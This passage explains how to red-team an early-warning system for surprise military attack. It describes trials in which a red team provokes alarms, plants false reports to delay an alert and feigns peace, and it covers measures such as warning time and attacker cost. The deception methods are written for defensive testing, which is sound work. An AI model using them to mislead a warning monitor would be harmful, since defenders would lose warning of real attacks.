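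| Trial | What the red team does | Comparison runs |
|---|---|---|
| Provoked alarms | Sets off as many alerts as its budget allows, and attacks at the end of some runs | Ordinary exercises that nobody staged to deceive |
| Planted contradictions | Prepares an attack for a fixed day and adds false reports to delay the alert | Crises in which honest sources disagree and no attack follows |
| False reassurance | Behaves peacefully for a long period while it prepares | Long periods in which the peaceful behaviour is genuine |

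Without the last set of comparison runs, a system that treated every sign of peace as unreliable would get a perfect score. A final trial should let the red team combine all three methods, as a real attacker could.

### What to measure

The most important result is the warning time left between the alert and the decision deadline. If testers record only whether the system raised an alert, they will count an alert that came a day too late as a success. In the earlier example, planted reports delayed the alert from day 5 to day 15, so the warning time fell from two days to minus eight. Testers should report the worst runs as well as the average. If nine runs leave three days of warning and the alert in the tenth comes a day late, the average is still 2.6 days, even though one attack in ten achieved surprise.

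For provoked alarms, testers should count how many false alarms each provocation adds to those that would have happened anyway. In the threshold example, 100 weeks of staged activity add about 7 false alarms at a threshold of 2 and about 18 at 1.3.

A true report is lost if the software or the analysts reject it or don't read it until after the deadline. Testers should count warnings of attack separately, because most of them can be lost even when the overall error rate is low.

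The attacker's cost includes money, people, time and failed attempts. The defender can compare versions of the system by dividing this cost by the number of additional successes. Suppose the attacker has to spend $10 million to lower its warning score by 0.7. With a threshold of 2, this raises its chance of achieving surprise from 15.9 to 38.2 percent, so each additional surprise costs about $45 million. With a threshold of 1.3, the chance rises from 4.5 to 15.9 percent, and each additional surprise costs about $88 million. The defender can weigh this benefit against the extra false alarms that the lower threshold causes.

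### What such tests cannot show

A red team can prove that the system has a weakness, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the system is secure. If the system catches all 20 attacks in a test, it could still be missing as many as 14 percent of attacks of the same kind. The test also provides little evidence about kinds of attack the red team didn't think of.

Red teams usually come from the defender's own side and may share its assumptions. For example, before October 2023, a red team of Israeli officers might never have tried crossing the Gaza border at more than the eight points Israeli military planners expected.

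A real attacker may also have years to prepare, while a red team has weeks. If Axelrod's model of timing is right, the attacker will save its best deception for a moment when much more is at stake than in any exercise. Defenders also behave differently in an exercise, because an official who calls up reserves in response to a simulated false alarm doesn't have to explain the decision to voters.

Exercises can't measure how often real attacks happen or how often a particular opponent will attempt deception, so the defender still has to estimate both from history and intelligence. Test results also go out of date when the operators retrain the model, add a channel or discover a leak. The operators should then repeat at least the trials that the change affects. An attacker who obtained a full report of the tests would learn which deceptions work, so the defender should share the red team's methods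 with far fewer people than its scores.
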